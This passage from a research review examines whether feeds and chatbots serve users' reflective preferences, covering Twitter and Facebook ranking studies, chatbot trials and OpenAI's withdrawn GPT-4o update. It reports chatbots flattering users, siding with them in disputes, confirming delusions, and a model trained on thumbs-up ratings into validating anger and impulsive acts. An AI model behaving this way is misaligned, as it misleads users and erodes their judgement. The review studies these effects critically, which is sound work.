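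Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the users' answers. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and selected the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger and partisan content and left readers happier.

But it reduced political hostility mostly by removing posts from the other side. Suppose a Democrat's twenty tweets include an insult aimed at Republicans, an insult aimed at Democrats and a polite argument by a Republican. He wants the first, rejects the second and doesn't mind the third. A feed that follows his answers drops the insult to Democrats and keeps the insult to Republicans, so it contains half as many insults as before, all aimed at people he already dislikes. The researchers found roughly this pattern. Hostility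 towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

The result complicates the idea that a system need only serve people's better judgement. Earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced users' bias towards their own race or religion, as if that bias were a reflex people would correct if asked. Milli and colleagues suggest that political bias may be partly deliberate. They also tried a variant that put less hostile tweets first whenever the user's scores tied. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side, but it added an aim that users had not stated.

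The researchers built the third feed from very few tweets, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. A platform with thousands to choose from might find civil tweets from the other side that users would welcome. But the researchers had each user's rating of every tweet, and a platform would have to predict most of those ratings. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they rated each tweet in a survey instead of scrolling past it.

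### Asking people while they scroll

Few people will rate every post in their feed. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos, designed to make giving feedback less of a chore. A user might tell the extension that she wants more science facts and no video games. While she scrolls, it asks whether borderline videos fit what she meant, and if she dislikes a gaming clip after watching several, it may suggest a new preference to add.

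The extension then has to change a feed it doesn't control. If fewer than 6% of her videos over 48 hours match something she wants more of, it searches for matching videos, then plays and likes them in a background tab. YouTube's recommender learns from these simulated views as if she had watched the videos. When the recommender responds too slowly, the extension inserts videos directly, and it removes those she wants to avoid.

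Barua and colleagues tested Compass for ten days with 15 people, whom they found through personal connections. Eight used the full system. The other seven used a simpler version, in which they could state preferences only on a separate page and had to press a button if their feed drifted. In the full version, 49.3% of the videos matched topics the user had asked to see more of, and these videos took up 58.7% of watch time. In the simpler version, the figures were 20.3% and 21.0%. Users of the full version refined their preferences 11.5 times each on average. The other seven made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot that the system was there.

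People with Compass received more of the videos they had requested, and they also spent about 1.5 times as long on each of these as on each of the others, based on average shares of videos and watch time. Their behaviour therefore partly agreed with their reflective preferences once the feed let them act on those preferences. The result also suggests why ordinary viewing data can underestimate such preferences, since people can't watch science videos that the feed never shows them.

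The study is much too small to settle anything, and both groups had more control than an ordinary YouTube user, so the comparison doesn't show how much Compass improves on the normal feed. Compass users felt more in control, but their higher rating for time well spent was not statistically significant. They mostly asked for topics, such as a football tournament or restaurants in New York, and seldom mentioned the pace of the feed or compulsive use. Compass might give the man in bed better videos at one in the morning without helping him get to sleep. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers fixed each session at 30 minutes.

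### Whether people will pay for a better recommender

Some economists and political scientists would like platforms to let users choose among recommendation algorithms, perhaps from rival companies. If people can recognise a recommender that serves them well, competition might achieve much of what regulation would. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) tested whether they can, using lotteries in place of products. Once an experimenter has measured how much risk a person likes, he can calculate which lottery suits that person best, whereas with a real feed he would have to guess what suits them.

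The 284 participants chose from lists of ten lotteries that could pay $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked lotteries purely by their value to the participant. The other also favoured lotteries that would cost a platform less. For example, if a cautious person valued a nearly certain $5 as much as a risky lottery worth $6 on average, the second algorithm would put the $5 first. Participants chose ten times with each algorithm. They saw which one was in use but were not told how either worked.

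Participants chose the top lottery 44.6% of the time with the algorithm that served their interests and 21.3% of the time with the other, so they did adapt. The second algorithm still cost them $0.70 in expected winnings per choice, or $0.57 after allowing for their attitude to risk. They took about 18 seconds to choose with either algorithm.

Each participant then received $1 and could spend it to raise the chance of getting one of the algorithms for the last ten choices. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average, participants spent 14 cents on the better algorithm, raising its chance to 57%. Since only one of the ten choices would count for payment, this raised their expected winnings by about 5 cents. Schleef calculates that spending nothing was the most profitable decision, whatever a participant's attitude to risk.

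More important for the policy, the amount people spent on the better algorithm was almost unrelated to how much it helped them, although they could tell that it was better on average. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers, though platforms might be able to charge for better recommendations.

This weakens the argument that people would leave a service that recommended badly. But the stakes were tiny, and the participants had only 20 choices to learn from and no description of either algorithm. A reviewer or a friend could quickly tell them more than they learned in the experiment. The lotteries also involved no temptation. Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they would pay 35 cents a month more for the recommender that catered to their ideals, but this was only a stated price, whereas Schleef's participants spent money they could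 have kept.

### The case that people get what they want

Much of this evidence can be used to argue that behaviour is a good guide to what people want. In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, people enjoyed the articles that attracted more clicks. Twitter users slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall. About 42% of participants in the time-limit experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones. The model predicts that even without self-control problems, people would spend about 107 minutes a day on the apps, still one of the larger parts of their leisure time.

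Social media also appears to be worth far more to its users than overuse costs them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, beyond anything they pay for it. On these figures, banning social media would be a poor remedy for overuse.

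This is good evidence that people value the services, but it doesn't show that their feeds are well designed. A grandmother may get great value from Facebook because her grandchildren post photographs there, but almost any ranking that showed her the photographs would give her the same value. Defending the present ranking requires comparing it with a feasible alternative, as Milli and colleagues did. They found that the engagement ranking did slightly better for tweets in general and worse for political tweets.

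Allcott and colleagues suggest a sharper test in their brief. They call a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance but use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if it leads people to spend extra time in a way they would have chosen beforehand. A better search tool and a feed that never ends could each add ten minutes to an evening, and only users' advance choices would distinguish them. The time-limit experiment applied this test to whole apps. None of these studies applied it to individual features, although a designer or a court would most need those results. The test is also limited because people may not know in advance how a feature they have never tried will affect them.

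### Changes that take longer than a trial

A trial that lasts a few weeks compares people whom the same services have already influenced for years. In the Twitter study, for example, the chronological list contained tweets from accounts each user followed. Users often find such accounts through the engagement ranking, so the ranking had already influenced the list it was compared with. Milli and colleagues note that their results do not include this influence.

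People who post also adapt. If angry posts reach more readers, writers may learn to produce more of them, and everyone then sees angrier posts whichever feed they use. An experiment that changes the feed for a sample of readers leaves the writers' incentives almost unchanged. In experiments by Guess and colleagues, also from 2023, changing the ranking on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on political hostility, measured between two weeks and three months after the change. These results are evidence against a large, quick effect on individual readers, but they don't rule out a slower one that works through what people write.

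Preference shift is even harder to test. Suppose a man gives up short videos for five weeks and doesn't go back to reading novels. Perhaps the videos never affected his taste for novels, or perhaps they weakened it and five weeks is too short for it to recover. Researchers could compare him with adults who have never used social media, but there are few of them, and they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

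Researchers could start with new users of feeds, but most of them are children, and the time-limit experiment included nobody under 18. Allcott and colleagues suspect that children form habits more easily and notice their self-control problems less. They also suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. If so, teenagers may have little interest in a tool that locks their apps, and an experimenter who offered them one could mistake that lack of interest for contentment.

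## Trials and self-reports of people who use chatbots

A chatbot writes each answer for the person who asked, whereas a feed selects from things other people have made. If someone describes a quarrel with his brother, the chatbot's answer may change how he sees the quarrel as well as how he spends the evening. Researchers have tested such effects in randomised trials lasting up to four weeks. Interviews and forum posts cover longer periods but come from people who chose to talk about their use.

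### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how often chatbots side with users who ask whether they did anything wrong, and what happens when the chatbots do. For example, a woman might ask this after an old friend finds out she was left out of the woman's birthday dinner.

Researchers tested eleven language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers judge whether the poster is to blame. Readers had ruled against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. On general requests for advice, the models also endorsed users' actions far more often than human advisers did.

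The researchers then asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict of their own, such as one in which they had excluded someone or interfered in someone else's business. Each participant discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one to treat whatever the participant had done as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified, according to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In two more experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read one reply, which either backed them or agreed with the forum's verdict.

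The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the flattering version than with the critical one. The trust scale runs from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7. The first column comes from the first of the two experiments with imagined disputes, and the second experiment gave similar results.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
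| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combines three questions: whether the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. People who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot scored about 10% lower on this measure. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote to the other person. 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one.

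People rated the flattering chatbot higher and trusted it more, although it left them less willing to make amends. Each participant used only one chatbot, but a company that compared average ratings would keep the flattering one. Participants often described it as fair or objective. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, people who were told that a human had written the reply trusted it more than people who believed an AI had written it, but flattery affected both groups about equally. Labelling advice as AI-written is therefore unlikely to protect people from the effects of flattery.

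The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may come from the critical version making people more apologetic than they would have been on their own. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval.

It also isn't clear that the people with real conflicts should have apologised. The researchers chose ambiguous situations, and the critical chatbot was instructed to condemn participants whatever they had done. If the woman left her friend out because the friend had insulted her husband, telling her to apologise might be bad advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because independent readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Flattery also had a larger effect in those disputes. But all three experiments measured effects straight after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised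 to anyone.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how chatbots that act like friends affect people over four weeks. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 70B while it ran. Adding the vector made the model warm, so that it joked, expressed emotion and talked about itself, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal.

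The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned them to one of five chatbot settings, from very cold to very warm. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers also randomised whether they discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, in points out of 100.

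| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm settings |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

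Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting and liking diverged, as they do in Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction. The averages move in that direction. Over the month, ratings of how engaging people found the warm chatbots fell by about 3 points. Sadness at the end of each week rose by about 2 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with the warm chatbots.

However, the measure of sadness is a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. People are often sad at the end of a holiday without craving another one. In the experiments on rats and cocaine users, wanting meant making an effort to get something, but the chatbot users all followed a fixed schedule and couldn't ask for extra conversations.

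The trial did include one test of behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% did so. On average, those with a warm chatbot were no more likely to say goodbye than those with a cold one.

The researchers also looked at how each person's answers changed. For 45% of participants, wanting and liking rose together, and for 23% wanting rose while liking fell. They estimated that for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more developed the second pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate was one in 11 when they compared emotional conversations with a warm chatbot to political ones with a cold one. But they classified people only by the direction of change, so someone who came to like the chatbot very slightly less counts the same as someone who came to dislike it.

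Talking to a warm chatbot for ten minutes a day for a month had no detectable effect on participants' emotional health or social lives, although it left them in a slightly better mood after each conversation. Participants also found the warm versions more engaging throughout the trial. These results could support keeping chatbots friendly, since there is little reason to remove friendliness if it does users no harm. But the trial can't settle whether it does, because critics of AI companions worry about people who talk to them for hours, and ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for sleep and friends.

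The trial gives better evidence of preference shift. The researchers assigned the settings at random and measured people's intentions beforehand, so they can attribute the 5.8-point increase in interest in AI companionship to the warm chatbots. In a separate study, a single session had no detectable effect on 1,506 other people's intentions a month later. Repeated use therefore seems to have changed what people wanted, although they may not act on the intentions they stated.

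People found the warm chatbots more engaging, but the difference was nearly three times as large after the first conversation as after the twentieth. Developers usually train on ratings from single conversations, which would therefore exaggerate how much people go on valuing warmth. Collecting ratings later would reduce this error, but the warm chatbots would still win because they still led after twenty sessions. A developer would have to look at helpfulness or health to see that the warm versions had no advantage on those measures.

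People also responded best to moderate warmth, and the warmest setting put some of them off. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the most appealing setting. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used, the model's sycophancy score rose with warmth, from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest. The trial therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the model's friendliness and how much from its tendency to agree with users.

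### Heavy use and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked 981 people to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about anything they liked, about personal matters such as what they were grateful for, or about impersonal ones such as the history of technology.

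The most worrying result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This held even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely, sociable or dependent people had been at the start. But nobody was assigned to use ChatGPT heavily, so this is a correlation. If a man's girlfriend left him in the second week, he might become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start of the month wouldn't account for the break-up, and the data would look much the same whether the chatbot made him lonelier or comforted him a little.

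The differences between the assigned groups were small. Participants who used the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower than those who used text on a five-point scale of emotional dependence, and 0.03 points lower on a four-point scale of loneliness. Participants assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points lower on dependence.

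Even these figures don't reflect random assignment alone, because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment itself affected. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and those with text 4.4. Comparing people who spent equal time therefore means comparing ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users, who may differ in other ways that could easily matter when the differences in results are this small.

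The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did time spent with other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that the season or the holidays could explain both changes. Most participants were far from addicted. After a week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

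The two month-long trials measured different things, which may explain why their results on personal conversations seem to conflict. In the British trial, people who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points out of 100 higher on reliance than those who discussed policy. In the American trial, personal topics were associated with slightly less dependence. The British measure includes acting on the chatbot's advice, which people are more likely to do when the conversation is about their own lives than when it is about government policy. The American measure covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and feeling a need for it.

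In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose an optional chatbot mode that developers would train and evaluate on longer-term outcomes, such as reduced regret or progress towards a person's goals. Users could also choose the chatbot's role: a concierge who does as asked, a collaborator, or a coach who challenges them.

The woman who left out her friend might choose the coach on a calm day, much as the man in bed might set a lock at noon. But the experiments on flattery suggest that she would rate the coach poorly on the evening it told her to apologise, and a company watching daily ratings might conclude that the mode had failed. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that long-term outcomes are hard to observe and give developers much less training data.

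### Accounts from forums and interviews

Trials of the general public include few people who have lost control of their chatbot use, but some of those people describe their experiences online. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums. They identified three types of addiction, which they call escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and epistemic rabbit holes. For example, a teenager might spend her nights in an endless fantasy story, a widower might talk to a simulated girlfriend, and a student might ask one question after another until three in the morning. Some of the accounts also involved sexual content.

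Shen and colleagues link the dependence to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which people get exactly what they want with very little effort. A feed infers what a viewer would like from his behaviour, but the teenager tells the chatbot which story she wants and gets it. The chatbot may fulfil her request perfectly, but its model of her wants leaves out whether she would approve of spending the night this way.

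The types may call for different remedies. According to users' own accounts, a substitute activity may work better for role-players than for others. The teenager could write her own stories or join a gaming group, but the widower would need other people, who are harder to find.

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 Americans who already used chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. They interviewed all 18, and over six months some also kept a diary for four weeks, joined a focus group or gave a final interview. Most had started with practical tasks, such as work or study, and moved on to personal matters without noticing. One participant couldn't remember how this shift had started and noticed it only when a conversation was upsetting.

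Several participants had lost access to therapy because of the cost or a move. One said $200 was too much and even a reduced rate was unaffordable. Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged or burdening their friends. Some described growing dependent on a chatbot that always took their side, and many kept using chatbots despite their worries.

One participant wished for a person to talk to and was sorry that a chatbot was the main outlet for their feelings. This is hard to classify as approval or disapproval, because the participant would rather have a friend but might well prefer the chatbot to nobody. Becker and Murphy made a similar point about unhappy addicts. Vecchione and colleagues warn that apparent over-reliance may reflect a lack of other support.

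Participants also blame the chatbots' design, including their constant availability and tendency to validate whatever users say. The interviews are good evidence that participants felt drawn in by these features, but they can't show why companies built chatbots this way. Establishing that would require company records.

### What self-selected accounts can show

Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. They found five kinds of complaint, including that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it blamed users for its own mistakes. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, give the same figure. Both papers describe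 a search on the same day that found the same numbers of posts, comments and users, so they appear to use the same data and count as one piece of evidence.

The 1.4% is a share of posts found by searching for words related to flattery, not the share of ChatGPT users who are addicted. The search would have missed people who were hooked for other reasons unless they also mentioned flattery. The researchers then estimated the share with a list of words, which could miss someone who writes "I can't put it down" and count someone who is joking. People also write about others, such as a partner who uses ChatGPT constantly, and one person can post many times. Noshin and Sultana say that their counts are estimates and don't give the true prevalence.

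A better word list wouldn't solve the problem, because people decide whether to post. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 users struggle to stop, and 20 of them post about it. Another 20 users post that they are happy with their use. Half the posts describe a struggle, although only 1% of users have one. If 1,000 users were struggling and 20 people from each group still posted, the share would still be half.

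Interview studies that recruit online have this problem too. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is based on interviews with 16 people who had a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were 18 to 25. The researchers found them through online communities and by contacting people who had already described their experiences in public. This method is likely to miss people who tried an AI girlfriend for a week and got bored, as well as people too ashamed to mention their relationship. The sample could therefore make such relationships look more or less troubled than they usually are.

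Personal accounts are also weak evidence about causes. A man may sincerely say that a chatbot ruined his social life when he had already begun to withdraw from his friends. He can describe what happened first and how it felt, but he doesn't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

Self-reports can still show that a pattern exists, and they contain details that researchers would not think to ask about. In the forum data, one user with anxiety said that when asked for figures about illnesses, ChatGPT supplied them without question and offered more, which made the anxiety worse. Because the chatbot did what the user asked, a survey about whether it was helpful might have recorded a success. Researchers could run a trial that randomly varies whether a chatbot asks anxious people why they want such figures before giving them.

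### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Shen and colleagues draw on a list of six components of behavioural addiction: thinking about the activity constantly, using it to change one's mood, needing more of it over time, feeling bad without it, letting it interfere with other parts of life, and failing to cut down. They report that some critics reject the idea of chatbot addiction because there is too little evidence that people suffer serious consequences or become unable to function.

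The critics have a good case, because several of these components also describe ordinary attachment. Someone newly in love thinks about her partner constantly, cheers up in his company and misses him when he is away, without being considered ill. Similarly, the participants who felt sad when their week of conversations ended may simply have enjoyed them. It may also be sensible for someone who can't afford therapy to rely on talking to a chatbot every evening.

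The forum data gives this objection some support. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often wanted affirmation from a chatbot and used it for emotional support. They conclude that removing all sycophancy may be a mistake. Calling these people addicts could make them ashamed of something that helps them, and might persuade a company to remove it.

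Shen and colleagues agree that researchers shouldn't treat everyday behaviour as illness, but they argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. In the accounts they collected, some people's use conflicted with the rest of their lives, and some people tried to stop and relapsed. Neither is a normal part of being fond of something. However, the accounts match the addiction literature partly because, when choosing forums and keywords, the researchers counted a post as relevant if it fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction.

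Chatbot addiction has no agreed clinical definition yet. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder requires that a person has lost control over gaming, puts it ahead of other interests and daily activities, and continues despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. A clinician could apply a similar standard to a patient who uses chatbots, but would need to know much more than most people write in forum posts.

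Someone who has deleted a companion app five times, and regretted reinstalling it each time, is a clear case of compulsive consumption, which doesn't require a diagnosis. The participant who would rather have had a human listener is harder to classify, but researchers could test such cases by offering people free counselling or regular company. If they then gave up the chatbot easily, it had probably been a substitute for human support. If they had the company they wanted and still couldn't stop, it would be easier to defend calling their use an addiction.

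## Company records and court evidence

Companies that run feeds and chatbots have evidence that outside researchers can rarely get. They can test a change on a random group of users, keep another group on the old version for months or years, and see who came back. Most of the results stay private. The rest have come out through leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own accounts. None of these gives a fair sample, because plaintiffs' lawyers look for the most damaging documents and companies choose what to publish.

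### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, such as conversations among friends and relatives. The new objective still measured engagement, but it gave more weight to a long exchange under a cousin's photograph than to a video someone watched without responding.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects the results of Facebook's tests of the change. The review followed a one-day workshop with 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms, and cites leaked Facebook documents throughout. In a 2018 test, Facebook compared users who had the new ranking with a group kept on the old one. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking.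 If that is a relative increase, 1,000 top ratings became 1,005. A survey of 100,000 people the same year found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it.

That second result is informative because the survey was so large. If Facebook split the sample evenly, it could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, much less than the gain of 0.09 that people reported after four weeks without Facebook. MSI therefore probably had little effect on the average user's well-being. But like the independent trials of feeds, the test would have missed any harm that came from writers adapting to the new ranking, because people in both groups would have seen those writers' posts.

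Comments were a worse guide to what people were glad to see for some subjects than for others. People were probably glad to see a birthday photograph that got 40 comments, but a post about an election may get 40 because it is false or insulting. In leaked analyses, the political and health posts with the most engagement tended to be of low quality. In a 2020 analysis, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2% that reached the most people. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

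In 2021 Facebook partly reversed the policy by no longer giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Two other platforms at the workshop also said they ranked political and health posts differently from other posts.

### Early results and later ones

Platforms distinguish engagement with a post from *retention*, which is whether people choose to come back. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking by predicted engagement increases both. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

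Platforms can retain more users by giving up some engagement. Many score posts for quality, for example by predicting whether a headline is clickbait. The effect of using these scores can reverse over time.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality scores, including one for clickbait | Posts seen up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity lower after two years |
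| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time instead of clicks alone | Fewer clicks | Better retention |

Platforms typically run an experiment for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. A team doing this would have kept the clickbait and dropped YouTube's penalty on tabloid videos. Both decisions would have hurt the company as well as its users.

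These results are some of the best evidence that behaviour can show what people want, as long as a company tracks it for long enough. People seem to leave services that show them poor content. But retention also rises when a service becomes a habit, and the experiment on time limits found that habits account for a good deal of use. Someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app looks like a loyal user. In Kleinberg and his colleagues' model, users keep coming back even when their visits are barely worthwhile, so a service can have good retention and still waste most of the time people spend on it.

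The review's evidence is also uneven. The figures above come from published or leaked sources, but many of its other claims rest on what participants said about their employers' private data.

### Survey answers and settings in working feeds

A platform might ask a small random sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict how everyone else would have answered, and use the predictions to rank posts. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers.

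A correlation of 0.2 means that the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers. They can still improve a feed noticeably if their errors are harmless, because a feed chooses from a very large number of posts. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves, the 1% of posts with the highest predictions would score about half a standard deviation above average on the real answers.

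Facebook's tests support the same conclusion. In a 15-day test in 2020, it ranked political posts partly by how people were predicted to answer the "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2022 analysis used a different signal, the small X that people press to dismiss a post. Ranking posts using predictions of who would dislike them raised "worth your time" scores by 3.3% and cut what the company called viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%.

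Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but that other surveys were not. The review found no clear public evidence on the question.

Survey answers depend heavily on the wording. Most people give a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale, so YouTube has used one that runs from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades in between. People also answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. According to the review, staff can try out wordings until they find an innocuous question whose answers justify demoting the posts they already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers tracked misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be a good policy, but answers to a question chosen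 this way reflect the company's standards more than what users want.

Platforms could also let people adjust the feed themselves, but usually only a few per cent do so at most. A test by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, suggests that this low use is weak evidence of what people want. According to a 2021 company document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, only 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% kept the counts hidden when they were hidden from the start. The first figure alone would suggest that almost nobody minds like counts, while the second suggests that about a third of people either prefer to hide them or don't care enough to change the setting. Massachusetts also cited company research from 2022 in which young users said that changing their notification settings was overwhelming.

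### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot companies have had less time to learn how their signals fail. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company added a new signal when training an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

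OpenAI trains its models against several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial alone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the main signal deducts one point when the chatbot calls a weak short story brilliant, and three changes each add 0.4 points for pleasing the writer. Any one change alone leaves flattery with a net penalty of 0.6 points, but all three together give it a net reward of 0.2, so training pushes the model towards it.

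OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its standard evaluations, which run on fixed sets of questions, showed no problem, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the user trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. The company should therefore have expected higher approval whether the model had become more helpful or only more flattering.

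Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off and were mostly worried about its tone. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy. It gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions because users had liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the longer account it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to testers' judgement, and to try some versions first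 with volunteers. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

The episode is good evidence that a real company can make the mistake that Williams and colleagues produced with simulated users, but weaker evidence that the thumbs signal in particular was responsible. OpenAI published no measurements of how sycophantic the model became, and it didn't report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away. It called its explanation an early assessment. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, whose motives are in question. Still, a company that only wanted more engagement would have had little reason to withdraw a popular model within four days.

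### How Claude users rated risky conversations

OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction assumes that people will eventually notice bad advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether they do. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The team used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that no researcher had to read them, and checked the classifications against human labels on a smaller set.

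They looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone with less control over their own life, which they call *disempowerment potential*.

| Risk | What counts as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Borrowed moral judgements | The user relies on Claude to say what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Borrowed decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

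Severe cases were rare, but at a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would be severe cases of the first kind. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

The figures measure risk rather than harm. Suppose a woman asks Claude to write a difficult message to her brother and sends it unchanged. Claude may have saved her an hour if the message expresses what she meant, but a message that makes her sound colder than she feels could damage the relationship. The transcript would look much the same in both cases because it doesn't record what she values.

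The researchers also examined more than 500,000 exchanges that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average for all three kinds of risk. Where the transcript contained signs that the risk had become real, the share was well below average for moral judgements and decisions, but still above average for distorted beliefs.

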